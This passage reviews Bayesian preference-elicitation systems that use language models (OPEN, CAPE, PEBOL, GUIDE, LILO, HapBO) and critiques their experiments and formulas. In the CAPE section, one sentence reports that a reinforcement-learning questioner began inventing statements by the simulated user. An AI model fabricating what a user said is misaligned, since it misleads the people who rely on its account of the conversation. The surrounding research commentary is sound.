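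Since every option has exactly two topics, adding the same amount to all ten weights would not change the probability of any answer. OPEN therefore cannot learn from its questions whether a reader prefers articles that cover more topics. This matters when OPEN predicts choices between real articles, because some cover more of the ten topics than others.

GPT-4 then puts the chosen question into words and invents an article for each option, with a title and a one-sentence description. The examples make the question more concrete but introduce details that the Bayesian model does not include. A keen cook might reject an invented article about airline meals, and OPEN would count this as evidence against an interest in food.

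### One question with four personas

OPEN approximates the posterior with a particle filter, which represents it as a sample of weight vectors. Handa and colleagues call each vector a persona because it describes one kind of reader the person might be. A small version with four topics and four equally likely personas shows how the method works.

| Persona | Politics | Science | Food | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
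| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

There are three ways to split these four topics into two pairs for comparison. For persona 1, an article about politics and sport has utility 3 and one about science and food has utility 0, so the Bradley–Terry model gives a 0.95 probability that persona 1 chooses the first article.

| The two options | Chance that personas 1 to 4 choose the first | Average entropy once the persona is known (bits) | EIG (bits) |
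|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and science, or food and sport | 0.95, 0.73, 0.27, 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Politics and food, or science and sport | 0.27, 0.27, 0.73, 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Politics and sport, or science and food | 0.95, 0.01, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

All three answers are about equally hard to predict, with a predictive entropy of 1 bit. OPEN would ask the last question because each persona has a clear preference and the personas disagree.

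Suppose the reader chooses politics and sport. After the Bayesian update, personas 1 and 3 have a probability of 49% each, persona 4 has 2% and persona 2 has 0.3%. The average weight for politics rises from 0.25 to 1.43, and the average weight for sport rises from 0.25 to 0.97. The average weight for food falls from 0.50 to −0.43, and the average weight for science falls from 0.50 to 0.01.

If OPEN kept the same personas throughout, it would soon put nearly all the probability on one of them, even if the reader was not much like any of the four. It avoids this by fitting a Gaussian to the reweighted personas after each answer and drawing a new set from it. With $p_{ik}$ for the weight that persona $i$ gives topic $k$, and $\omega_i$ for the persona's new probability, the usual formulas for the mean and variance are

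$$\mu_k = \sum_i \omega_i\, p_{ik}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \sum_i \omega_i\, (p_{ik} - \mu_k)^2$$

The formulas in the paper's appendix average the probabilities $\omega_i$ instead of the topic weights. With $N$ personas, that average is always $1/N$, whatever the reader answers, so an implementation needs the formulas above.

If the fitted Gaussian has a separate mean and variance for each topic, as these formulas imply, it loses the correlations between topics. Of the two likely personas in the example, the one who likes science also cares more about politics and dislikes food. New personas drawn from the Gaussian would combine these tastes independently, much as they would under Guo and Sanner's independent weights. Four personas are also far too few for real use. The standard deviation of the weight for sport drops from 0.83 to 0.19 after a single answer, mainly because the two likely personas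 agree about sport.

### What the study compared

Handa and colleagues took the design of their user study largely from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, which introduced GATE. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and had each one answer questions for five minutes. The participants then saw the headlines and openings of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles and chose between the articles in each pair. Everyone saw the same pairs, made by pairing 30 articles at random.

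To predict these choices, OPEN has GPT-4 score each real article on each topic, then uses the personas to infer which article the participant would probably prefer. The alternative was to show GPT-4 the conversation and ask it to guess the choice. Combining different questions and predictors gave six conditions.

| Questions chosen by | Form of the question | Predictions by | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
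| OPEN | Comparison in words | OPEN | 44 |
| GPT-4 | Comparison in words | OPEN | 48 |
| OPEN | Comparison of feature vectors, with a description of each feature | OPEN | 39 |
| OPEN | Comparison in words | GPT-4 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | Comparison in words | GPT-4 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | Open-ended | GPT-4 | 39 |

The score is the gain in prediction accuracy over its starting point, summed over the length of the interview, so methods that learn quickly score higher. If accuracy rises by 20 percentage points and stays there, a five-minute interview scores 80 point-minutes when the rise comes after one minute and 20 when it comes after four. Handa and colleagues present the scores in a bar chart with standard errors, but give no values or significance tests in the text.

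Using OPEN for both the questions and the predictions gave the highest score. The score was lower when GPT-4 chose the comparisons and OPEN made the predictions, which suggests that choosing questions by EIG helps. But the prompt probably put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. It required each question to cover a different aspect of the person's preferences, but finding out whether someone prefers politics to food may require comparing two topics they chose in earlier questions. One participant complained that the questions never compared their earlier choices with each other.

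OPEN also scored higher than GPT-4 at predicting people's preferences from their answers to OPEN's questions. Handa and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was poor at working out preferences from a series of choices, and that it helps to keep explicit track of the weights. The score may exaggerate this difference because it subtracts each method's starting accuracy. OPEN begins with average weights of about zero, so its first predictions are close to random. GPT-4 can begin by guessing which article most people would prefer, and if it often guesses right, it has less room to improve. The starting and final accuracy for each condition would show whether the difference is exaggerated, but the text does not give them.

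Participants who had to interpret the feature vectors themselves did much worse, and one described being "thoroughly confused". Handa and colleagues take this as evidence that putting questions into words with a language model is essential. The result shows that people need the questions in words, but a simple template could also have produced "politics and sport, or science and food?" from the vectors. The study did not compare GPT-4's invented articles with such a template.

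### Open-ended questions did better with GPT-4 as the predictor

When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions far outperformed comparisons, whether OPEN or GPT-4 had chosen the comparisons. OPEN has the best overall score only because its prediction method improved results more than open-ended questions did, and that method cannot use open-ended answers. The study therefore does not show that comparisons are better than open-ended questions. Handa and colleagues recognise this and suggest looking for a way to combine open-ended questions with OPEN's predictions.

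Open-ended answers can contain much more information than comparisons, which give at most 1 bit each. Identifying a person's two favourite topics out of ten means choosing among 45 possible pairs, which takes at least six comparisons. A reply such as "mostly politics and cooking" does it in one turn, and might also mention an interest outside those ten. But participants found GPT-4's open-ended questions repetitive, and one thought the chatbot had its own "agenda".

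People also tend to answer open-ended questions briefly. In the user study for *ProCompNav* (2026), a system that asks questions to work out which object a person wants it to find, all 20 participants preferred binary questions to open-ended ones. The median time per question was 2.69 seconds for binary questions and 9.25 for open-ended ones. Of the open-ended answers in Korean, 89% had three words or fewer, whereas the language model that played the user in the main experiments gave long replies. Tests with simulated users may therefore make open-ended questions look more useful than they are. *ProCompNav*'s questions concern an object the person already has in mind, so these results may not apply to people who are still working out what they like.

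One way to use open-ended answers in a Bayesian model is to translate them into comparisons. *LILO* (2025) does this for Bayesian optimisation. A language model reads the person's comments and infers which result they would prefer in each pair of results so far, and a Gaussian process then learns a utility function from these inferred preferences. A single comment can provide many comparisons, but if the language model misreads the comment, many of them may be wrong in the same way.

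### People's own rankings predicted badly

OPEN infers weights from participants' choices. Handa and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, asking people which topics matter to them, and found that it predicted their choices poorly. At the end of the study, participants ranked the ten topics by importance, and the researchers turned these rankings into weights that fell either linearly or exponentially from the top topic to the bottom.

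People may not know their own tastes well, as GATE's participants also found when they saw the test cases. But some of the error comes from using rankings, because OPEN's predictions also became worse when Handa and colleagues replaced its learned weights with the ranking those weights implied. A ranking does not record whether someone slightly prefers politics to food or cares only about politics. It also puts a topic that bores a person close to one they actively avoid, while OPEN can give the avoided topic a negative weight.

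A later experiment suggests that people can describe their preferences more usefully when they comment on a choice they have just made. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), participants made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some participants saw three conclusions that a model might draw from it, for example that they like emotional depth. They could confirm or remove each conclusion or, in another version, change its strength. The model used their responses as a prior for the weights.

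| Form of feedback | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas (percentage points) | Change in accuracy, films (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change the strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the improvements were statistically significant, but the drop of 0.7 was not. The feedback helped most after only a few choices, when the choices themselves gave little information. Participants preferred the model's summary of their tastes when it included their feedback, even in the version that did not improve predictions for films. Users' approval is therefore not good evidence that a system has learned their preferences correctly.

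### Finding features in real options

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN in one domain, with one language model and a fixed list of features. The fixed list is the main limitation. If a reader cares most about whether an article is funny, OPEN can only attribute their choices to the ten topics on its list, and more questions will not correct the error. Handa and colleagues prompt the language model only for topics, so it is unlikely to produce features such as length or tone. They suggest that a future version of OPEN could add features during the interview when its predictions remain uncertain.

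Later systems find features from the options rather than from a description of the domain. *FaST* (2025) gives GPT-4o a whole questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, with all the possible responses, and asks which features distinguish the responses. The prompt leaves out users' choices, so the same features are used for every user.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use pairs of real options. For each pair, a language model lists reasons for choosing either one, then condenses the reasons from all the pairs into 10 or 15 features, such as suspense or humour. To measure a feature, the model judges which of two options has more of it, and a Bradley–Terry model turns many of these judgements into a score for each option. Finally, they convert each option's description into a text embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, and find the direction in the embedding space that best matches each feature's scores.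 The system can then score new options without further judgements from the language model.

With 20 choices per participant, ten features found this way predicted choices better than ten random directions in the embedding, by 8.1 percentage points for actions in moral dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. Random directions are a weak baseline, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test a feature list written from a description alone, as in OPEN. They also did not choose the questions by information gain, so the experiment tests only the features.

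The language model's judgements can be biased too. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) also scores items from pairwise judgements, but its statistical model accounts for any tendency to favour an item because of its position in the prompt or to mention some features more readily than others. It also flags features that the judgements cannot score reliably. OPEN has no comparable check, so if GPT-4 gives an article the wrong topic values, the prediction will be wrong even when the person's weights are right.

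### Learning which preferences go together

OPEN's prior treats the ten weights as independent and takes only their ordering from GPT-4. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, instead learn from earlier users' preferences. Their system, CAPE, infers how a person wants an AI assistant to answer, such as how much detail or how many analogies to include. Suppose half of users want detailed explanations, and 80% of those also want worked examples, compared with 20% of the rest. If a new user asks for detail, the probability that they want examples rises from 50% to 80%, whereas a model with independent weights would leave it at 50%.

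CAPE represents these patterns with a hidden variable that describes the user, such as their type. Each answer updates the belief about this variable, which changes the predictions for every other preference. CAPE asks directly about one criterion at a time and chooses the one with the highest EIG about the hidden variable. This may not be the criterion that is hardest to predict, because an unusual preference may reveal little about the others.

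Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, with five questions per conversation. The simulated users cared about only 2 to 4 of 15 criteria on average, so most random questions would have been wasted. CAPE's belief model has only about 12,000 parameters, but CAPE's final responses scored 80.8% for agreement with the users' preferences. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, scored 68.5%.

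Most of CAPE's advantage came from the learned correlations, while choosing questions adaptively saved about one more question per conversation. OPEN may therefore gain more from a better prior than from a better rule for choosing questions. However, CAPE needs complete preference profiles from earlier users, while OPEN can start without any. CAPE's results also come entirely from simulated users, who gave short answers and volunteered nothing. When Bose and colleagues made the simulated users more talkative, the reinforcement-learning system began to invent statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

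### Continuous attributes and imaginary flats

News topics are simple features, since an article is either about sport or not. Rent and floor area vary continuously, and Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, adapted OPEN's ranking prior to such attributes. Their system helps people choose a home. A language model interviews the client with at most five questions, then returns a ranking of the attributes and limits such as the highest acceptable price. The system draws a weight for each attribute from a Gaussian with a mean of zero and a variance of

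$$\frac{s_i^2}{\max_j s_j^2} \cdot \frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the attribute's rank and $s_i^2$ is how much the attribute varies among the homes on the list. Dividing by the rank avoids OPEN's problem with the last feature, because the variance never reaches zero.

The system uses these weights to answer five random comparisons on the client's behalf and fits a Gaussian process to the answers. It then asks the client 25 comparisons, chosen by the expected utility of the best option (EUBO). To make the search easier, a neural network called an autoencoder compresses the 12 attributes into six numbers, and the Gaussian process works with those. The system searches this smaller space for a pair of points, and the autoencoder converts each point back into a description of a flat that may not exist.

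Eichelbeck and colleagues tested the system on 94,815 homes in Madrid, with language models playing the clients. The table shows the proportion of pairs that the system ordered correctly at the end, for three ways of setting the initial weights and two language models. The 95% confidence intervals are between ±0.02 and ±0.03.

| Source of the initial weights | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b |
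|---|---|---|
| Language model gives the weights directly | 0.488 | 0.558 |
| Drawn at random, using the language model's ranking | 0.613 | 0.573 |
| Fixed weights set by hand | 0.605 | 0.565 |

With Gemini, the ranking did 25% better than the directly stated weights, which were no better than guessing. With gpt-oss-120b, the difference almost disappeared. The ranking did not clearly beat the fixed weights with either model. The evidence for using the autoencoder is stronger. Without it, the fixed weights gave an accuracy of 0.539 with Gemini and 0.504 with gpt-oss-120b.

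The formula for the prior may explain why the ranking adds so little. Because the prior has a mean of zero, a client who ranks a low price first is as likely to get a positive weight on price as a negative one, so in half of all runs the five invented answers would favour expensive homes. The variances also depend on the units. Prices in Madrid have a standard deviation of about 417,000 euros, and floor areas have one of 67 square metres. Applied literally, the formula makes a typical weight on floor area more than a thousand times smaller than the one on price, even for a client who ranks area first and price last. Measuring every attribute on a common scale and recording whether the client wants more or less of it would fix both problems.

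## PEBOL and Bayesian optimisation of a language model's questions

OPEN's readers could compare politics with food because they knew what both were. Someone choosing among 100 restaurants in an unfamiliar city can't say which of two they prefer if they have heard of neither. For this reason, Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, dropped comparisons and ratings of items. One of them, Scott Sanner, had chosen comparisons for his 2010 system with Guo because they take little effort to answer. Their new system, PEBOL, asks about one aspect at a time, such as whether the person likes bakeries, and uses each restaurant's description to infer what the answer implies about it.

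Austin and colleagues also wanted more control than a prompt gives. A language model that interviews people about a catalogue needs every item's description in its prompt, and nothing ensures that it explores widely enough. In a dialogue they picked to illustrate this, GPT-3.5 received a "yes", asked a follow-up on the same theme, then repeated it word for word. PEBOL instead uses Bayesian optimisation to choose one item and gives the language model only that item's description to write the question from.

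### A separate belief for every item

PEBOL gives each item a utility between 0 (complete dislike) and 1 (complete liking). It represents uncertainty about each utility with a Beta distribution, whose parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like counts of evidence for and against the item. The mean is $\alpha / (\alpha + \beta)$. Every item starts at Beta(1,1), which is uniform between 0 and 1, and the distributions are independent of one another.

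At each turn, PEBOL picks an item and prompts GPT-3.5 to name an aspect of the item in at most three words, without repeating any earlier aspect. It then prompts the model again to turn the aspect into a yes/no question. For example, the model extracted "patriotism" from the description of the 1941 film *Meet John Doe* and asked whether the user was interested in films with patriotic themes.

### Entailment as a response model

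The system then uses a natural language inference model to work out what the answer implies about the other 99 items. Such a model estimates the probability that one text implies another. For example, "I want to watch Iron Man" implies "I want to watch a superhero movie", but not the reverse. PEBOL converts the answer into a short phrase, "patriotism" for a yes and "not patriotism" for a no. For each item, the model estimates the probability $w$ that its description implies this phrase. The model is small enough, at 400 million parameters, to score the whole list at every turn.

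The model assigns probabilities to three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. PEBOL ignores the neutral label and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 1. This is awkward because neutral is the natural label when a description does not mention the aspect.

The update adds the score to one parameter and the remainder to the other:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + w, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + (1 - w)$$

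Suppose a restaurant scores 0.9 on the first answer and 0.2 on the second. The first score changes the belief about the restaurant from Beta(1,1) to Beta(1.9,1.1), with a mean of 0.63. The second changes it to Beta(2.1,1.9), with a mean of 0.525.

Austin and colleagues derive this rule from a model in which the description agrees with the answer with probability $w$ if the user likes the item and $1 - w$ if they don't. The exact belief is then a mixture of two Beta curves, and the number of curves would grow with every answer, so they replace the mixture with a single curve. They give the two curves weights of $w$ and $1 - w$, but the correct weights are proportional to $w\alpha$ and $(1-w)\beta$. This makes little difference in the restaurant example, where the exact mean after two answers is 0.540. It matters more for a score of 0.5, which carries no information under their model and should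 leave the belief unchanged. PEBOL's rule instead lowers the mean of an item at Beta(3,1) from 0.75 to 0.70 and slightly narrows its curve.

Because every item receives a score at every turn, $\alpha + \beta$ is always the same for all of them. After $t$ answers it equals $t + 2$, and the mean is

$$\frac{1 + w_1 + \dots + w_t}{t + 2}$$

PEBOL's recommendations are therefore just the items with the highest total entailment scores.

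### Choosing the item to ask about

Bayesian optimisation must balance exploitation (looking where the belief is already favourable) against exploration (looking where it is uncertain). Austin and colleagues tried five rules for choosing where to look.

Thompson sampling draws one random utility from each item's belief and picks the item with the highest draw. Suppose a second restaurant has scored 0.9 and 0.8, which gives its belief a mean of 0.675. If the only other restaurant were the one at 0.525, Thompson sampling would still pick that one about three times in ten. As the beliefs narrow, it picks the restaurant with the higher mean more often.

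The upper confidence bound rule picks the item whose belief has the highest value at a chosen percentile. Normally, an item can have a high value there because of either a high mean or a lot of uncertainty. In PEBOL, however, $\alpha + \beta$ is equal for all items, so the item with the highest mean also has the highest value at every percentile. The rule therefore picks the same item as the greedy rule, which takes the highest mean, unless there is a tie. Austin and colleagues observe that the two rules performed similarly. The small differences must come from ties, variation in the language model's output, or the entailment model's settings, which they chose separately for each rule.

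A fourth rule picks the item with the largest variance. Austin and colleagues call it entropy reduction, although it does not calculate how much an answer would reduce entropy. When items have equal totals, it picks the one whose mean is closest to 0.5. The fifth rule picks at random. Of the five, only Thompson sampling balances exploration and exploitation. The confidence-bound rule would too if items began with different amounts of evidence, for instance from earlier users.

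### The experiment

Austin and colleagues took 100 items from each of three datasets: Yelp restaurants in Philadelphia, MovieLens films, and Recipe-MPR recipes. For each dataset, they used GPT-3.5 to simulate 100 users who each wanted exactly one item. The simulator's prompt contained that item's description, and it could only answer yes or no. The baselines were GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, and the item lists had to be short because the baselines' prompts included all 100 descriptions and the conversation so far.

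The measure was mean reciprocal rank. A system scores 1 if the wanted item is first on its list of ten recommendations, 1/2 if it is second, and so on, and 0 if the item is missing. The table gives the average after ten questions.

| Method | Restaurants | Films | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBOL, Thompson sampling | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| PEBOL, largest variance | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| PEBOL, upper confidence bound | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
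| PEBOL, highest mean | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| PEBOL, random item | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Gemini Pro, prompted | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

PEBOL's best rule beat the best prompted model on every dataset, by 0.27 to 0.17 on restaurants, 0.18 to 0.15 on films and 0.17 to 0.16 on recipes. The gap is large only on restaurants, and the 95% confidence intervals there still overlap (0.20 to 0.34 for PEBOL and 0.12 to 0.23 for the prompted model). The comparison also favours PEBOL because it takes the best of five rules for each dataset. Thompson sampling alone did worse than Gemini on recipes. Comparing PEBOL with GPT-3.5 is fairer because GPT-3.5 also wrote PEBOL's questions, and the best rule led it by 0.06 to 0.15.

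The selection rules also gave similar results on restaurants and films, where picking the item at random did about as well as picking the one with the highest mean. On recipes, random picking did much worse. Bayesian optimisation therefore adds little on restaurants and films, and most of PEBOL's advantage there probably comes from asking about short aspects and scoring every item against the answer.

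Keeping a list of the aspects already asked about mattered more. Without it, Thompson sampling fell from 0.27 to 0.16 on restaurants, from 0.18 to 0.14 on films and from 0.13 to 0.09 on recipes. The language model presumably repeated questions, and PEBOL counts each repeated answer as fresh evidence even though it adds no information. Rounding the entailment scores to 0 or 1 also reduced performance. On restaurants, Thompson sampling fell only from 0.27 to 0.24, but the greedy rule fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

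To test the effect of noise, Austin and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the answers with coin tosses, which makes about one answer in eight or one in four wrong. On restaurants, Thompson sampling's score fell to 0.14 at the lower noise level and 0.12 at the higher, while Gemini's fell to 0.09 and 0.07. On films, Thompson sampling lost most of its lead with a quarter of the answers random, scoring 0.07 against Gemini's 0.06. The largest-variance rule held up best on recipes, scoring 0.15 with a quarter of the answers random and 0.09 with half.

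### Why ten answers did not find the item

A random ranking of 100 items scores about 0.03, so PEBOL gained some information from the answers. But seven perfect yes/no answers can distinguish 128 items, and PEBOL had ten answers. A system that narrowed the list to 11 restaurants and ordered them at random would score 0.27. Going from 100 candidates to 11 takes 3.2 bits of information, or about a third of a bit per answer.

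One possible cause is that PEBOL treats an answer as a separate rating of each item, although in this experiment the answer is evidence about which single item the user wants. This would make no difference to the ranking if every entailment score were 0 or 1 and always correct. The wanted item would then get the highest possible score, tied only with items that fit every answer. The shopping system, which eliminates products that contradict an answer, would keep exactly the same items.

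This changes with graded scores. If the user wants only one item, and each score is a good estimate of how likely someone who wants that item is to give a particular answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the item's scores, whereas PEBOL adds them. Adding ranks a restaurant with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.02 above one that scored 0.6 three times, by 1.92 to 1.8. Multiplying makes the second restaurant about twelve times as likely as the first. Adding is safer when the entailment model occasionally makes large errors, but it wastes information when the model is reliable.

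The form of the belief probably does more harm to the choice of questions. Every answer adds 1 to $\alpha + \beta$ for every item, whether the question splits the list in half or concerns something that all the restaurants share. The belief therefore doesn't measure how informative a question is. PEBOL takes an aspect from one item without checking how many others have it. For example, GPT-3.5 extracted "French pastries" from the description of the bakery chain Le Pain Quotidien. A question about an aspect that only 6 of 100 items have provides 0.33 bits on average, even if nobody makes a mistake. Such questions alone would explain the observed rate.

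The experiment cannot separate these causes from errors by the entailment model. Austin and colleagues could have separated them by running the same questions and scores through a belief about which single item the user wants, but they did not try this. Wanting a single item is also more typical of their test than of real life. Many diners would be happy with any of a dozen restaurants, and separate utilities describe these diners better than a search for one target does.

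Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL only with simulated users, which they name as a limitation. As in the shopping experiment, these users could consult a full description of the item they wanted. PEBOL's premise, that people find questions about aspects easier than comparisons of unfamiliar items, is plausible, but the study did not test it.

### A retest on investment portfolios

In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) rebuilt PEBOL and OPEN with a newer language model, GPT-5.4 mini, and compared them with their own system. The task was to recommend one of 75 investment portfolios to a simulated client. They used five types of client, with 50 runs of 15 questions for each. The table shows the average regret, which is the difference in utility between the best portfolio and the recommended one.

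| System | After 1 question | After 5 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE, reduced to comparisons with no prior data | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| GUIDE with its prior data and new dimensions, comparisons only | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| GUIDE, all question types | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

GUIDE represents its belief as a sample of 200 weight vectors over dimensions such as risk tolerance, and it ties each dimension to measured features of the portfolios. The prior comes from a survey of investors, and the language model can propose further dimensions during the conversation. The full system can ask for a comparison, ask directly which dimension matters more, or ask about a firm rule, such as a limit on risk. It picks the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG) about the ranking of the portfolios, after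 some corrections.

GUIDE can also learn from free text. A language model judges what a remark implies for each dimension, and the system raises the probability of the weight vectors that agree with that judgement. PEBOL's entailment model has to judge every item separately, whereas one judgement about risk tolerance changes GUIDE's estimates for all 75 portfolios.

The simplest version of GUIDE, which asks only for comparisons, ended with less than a quarter of PEBOL's regret. The test favoured GUIDE in several ways. The clients' hidden utilities were weighted sums of portfolio features, which is close to what GUIDE assumes. GUIDE also ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.7. Above all, a simulated client with a utility function can compare any two portfolios, and Austin and colleagues gave up comparisons because they doubted that people can. The result shows that weights over measured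 features are an efficient way to learn such a utility, but it doesn't show whether an investor could answer the questions.

Asking more kinds of question did not always help. The full system had its lowest regret after five questions, and by the fifteenth it had higher regret than the version that asked only comparisons. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that some late questions looked informative but disturbed a belief that already fitted well.

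### From comments to comparisons

PEBOL chooses from a fixed list, whereas *LILO*, which turns a person's comments into comparisons, applies Bayesian optimisation to designs that someone still has to build or simulate, such as choices of thickness for the parts of a car. In each round, the system tests a batch of designs and a language model asks the decision-maker about the results, choosing its questions without calculating information gain. The same model then uses the answers to label up to 64 pairs of results. The system refits its Gaussian process to these labels and uses it to pick the next designs by their expected improvement over the best so far.

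The experiments covered ten simulated problems, each with eight rounds of two questions. Llama 3.3 played both the interviewer and the decision-maker. LILO did better than a system that received two comparisons per round, and generally better than one that learned the exact utilities of two designs per round, especially in the early rounds. A single message per round could outperform 8 to 16 comparisons. On the three problems where the researchers checked, the language model labelled 85% of pairs correctly after the first round and over 90% later. Asking it to score each result numerically worked less well than asking it to compare results. Over 16 rounds, the systems with comparisons or exact utilities caught up with LILO and sometimes overtook it.

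The estimate that one message is worth 8 to 16 comparisons is probably too high, because LILO also received an opening message about the decision-maker's goals, which the other two systems did not. In one problem, the opening message stated the four values that made up the ideal result. The table gives the utility of the best design after eight rounds on this problem and on two others that used the same simulator.

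| Decision-maker's goal | LILO | Comparisons | Exact utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match four stated values | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Keep every measure high | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Reach a threshold on each measure | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

LILO led in the early rounds on all three, but it kept a large lead only where the first message had revealed the answer. A person who could state their ideal result that exactly would have little need for preference elicitation. The simulated decision-maker also had access to the true utility of every design while it wrote its comments. Its comments on the thermal comfort problems were vaguer, for example that the air felt stale, which is closer to how people talk.

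### Expert advice as a prior

A misread comment can mislead a search, and Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HapBO*, limit how much harm it can do. Their system uses language only once, before the search begins. A language model translates an expert's advice into a fixed vocabulary, and an ordinary program converts that into a function $\pi(x)$, which runs from 0 for unpromising settings to 1 for promising ones. The search then multiplies its acquisition function by

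$$M(x) = (1 - \alpha) + \alpha\,\pi(x)$$

where $\alpha$, between 0.1 and 0.9, is the trust placed in the advice. (It has nothing to do with PEBOL's $\alpha$.) At the highest level of trust, a setting that the expert considers hopeless keeps a tenth of its score. If the data make it look good enough, the search will still try it.

On 40 problems of tuning machine-learning models, HapBO ended with an average regret of 0.0026, compared with 0.0092 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation and 0.0048 for BORA, a method that consults a language model during the search. Random forests, one of the five model families, accounted for about 70% of the gap between HapBO and ordinary optimisation. The advice made almost no difference on two of the other families. HapBO used about 15,000 tokens for each problem, while LLAMBO, a method with a language model inside the loop, used nearly 80,000 for each query.

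Giroux and colleagues also used data from experiments that stimulated rats' brains to produce muscle movements. On this data, the language model's own knowledge did not improve the search, but with one informative sentence from an expert, the search reached ordinary optimisation's final level in less than half as many queries. When given deliberately false advice on the tuning problems, HapBO started badly but recovered better than every other method that used language except BORA. With few queries, bad advice can still leave HapBO behind a search without advice.

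These objectives were measurements, and Giroux and colleagues did not test the method on preferences. A letting agency could use a client's opening description in the same way, as a prior that later answers can outweigh. HapBO cannot revise the advice once the search has started. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) instead puts a language-model agent in charge of the search. The probabilistic model proposes the next experiment, and the agent can accept, adjust or override the proposal and take in new instructions along the way. This is more flexible, but it removes the fixed limit on how far a misunderstanding can lead the search astray.

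People have begun to take part in such studies. In *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), ten specialists checked plain-language rules before these guided software tuning, and each search was limited to 24 evaluations. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares ways for users to give feedback to a Bayesian optimiser. An interface that mixed ratings with rankings did significantly better than the others, both in the feedback users gave and in the utility the optimiser inferred from it.

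## Which comparisons people can answer

Many of the systems described so far assume that comparisons are easy to answer. Most experiments on them used simulated users, who can compare any two options and make mistakes at a rate set by a formula. A few studies have asked people how hard the questions are, or have simulated users who find some too hard to answer.

### Comparing two options or ranking several

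*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a system learns more when people rank several options. The system models utility with a Gaussian process and uses expected improvement to choose one new option at each step. In the pairwise format, the person compares the new option with the winner of the previous question. In the ranking format, they insert it into a sorted list of all the options they have seen so far. In the clustering format, they name the best option and sort the others into groups, such as good and bad.

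A pairwise comparison gives at most 1 bit of information, whereas placing a tenth option in a ranked list of nine can give up to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. However, much of that extra information may be about the order of options the person would never choose.

In simulations with five objectives, pairwise comparisons led to worse options than the other formats for the same number of questions, especially when answers were noisy. Ranking generally did best. However, each time a new option was added to the list, the simulated user judged every option again with fresh noise, whereas a real person would probably leave most of the old order alone. The simulated user therefore made 54 noisy judgements to rank ten options, compared with 18 to answer nine pairwise comparisons.

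Zintgraf and colleagues then collected 50 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read a description of a fictional person's preferences and chose between job offers for that person. The jobs differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. Participants had one minute for each question format, and in that time they answered about 15 comparisons, compared with 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions.

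All three formats led to jobs of similar utility, so ranking's advantage in the simulations did not carry over. Zintgraf and colleagues describe this result in one place as utility per question and in another as utility over time. If the formats tied per question, comparisons were the most efficient, because people answered at least 50% more of them per minute.

Participants still most often chose ranking as their preferred format for a decision-making tool, and clustering was the least popular. However, slightly more of them found ranking too much effort, and they most often felt that the pairwise version understood their preferences. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that ranking gives people more control and lets them see earlier options next to the new one. Because the participants were applying someone else's preferences, the study provides little evidence about how hard it is to work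 out one's own.

In a second study, two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used the system to choose traffic control settings for a busy area. They had 75 candidates, each described by 11 measures of delays and queues, and stopped when they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Format used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise questions and time | 22 in 4 min 6 s | 20 in 2 min 37 s |
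| Ranking questions and time | 8 in 1 min 43 s | 12 in 6 min 14 s |

Ranking took about half as many questions as pairwise comparison but slightly more time in total. Each expert spent longer on the format they used first, so practice probably affected the times. Both experts preferred ranking. They reached the same setting with ranking but different ones with pairwise comparison. With only two experts and no known right answer, their agreement is weak evidence that ranking is more accurate.

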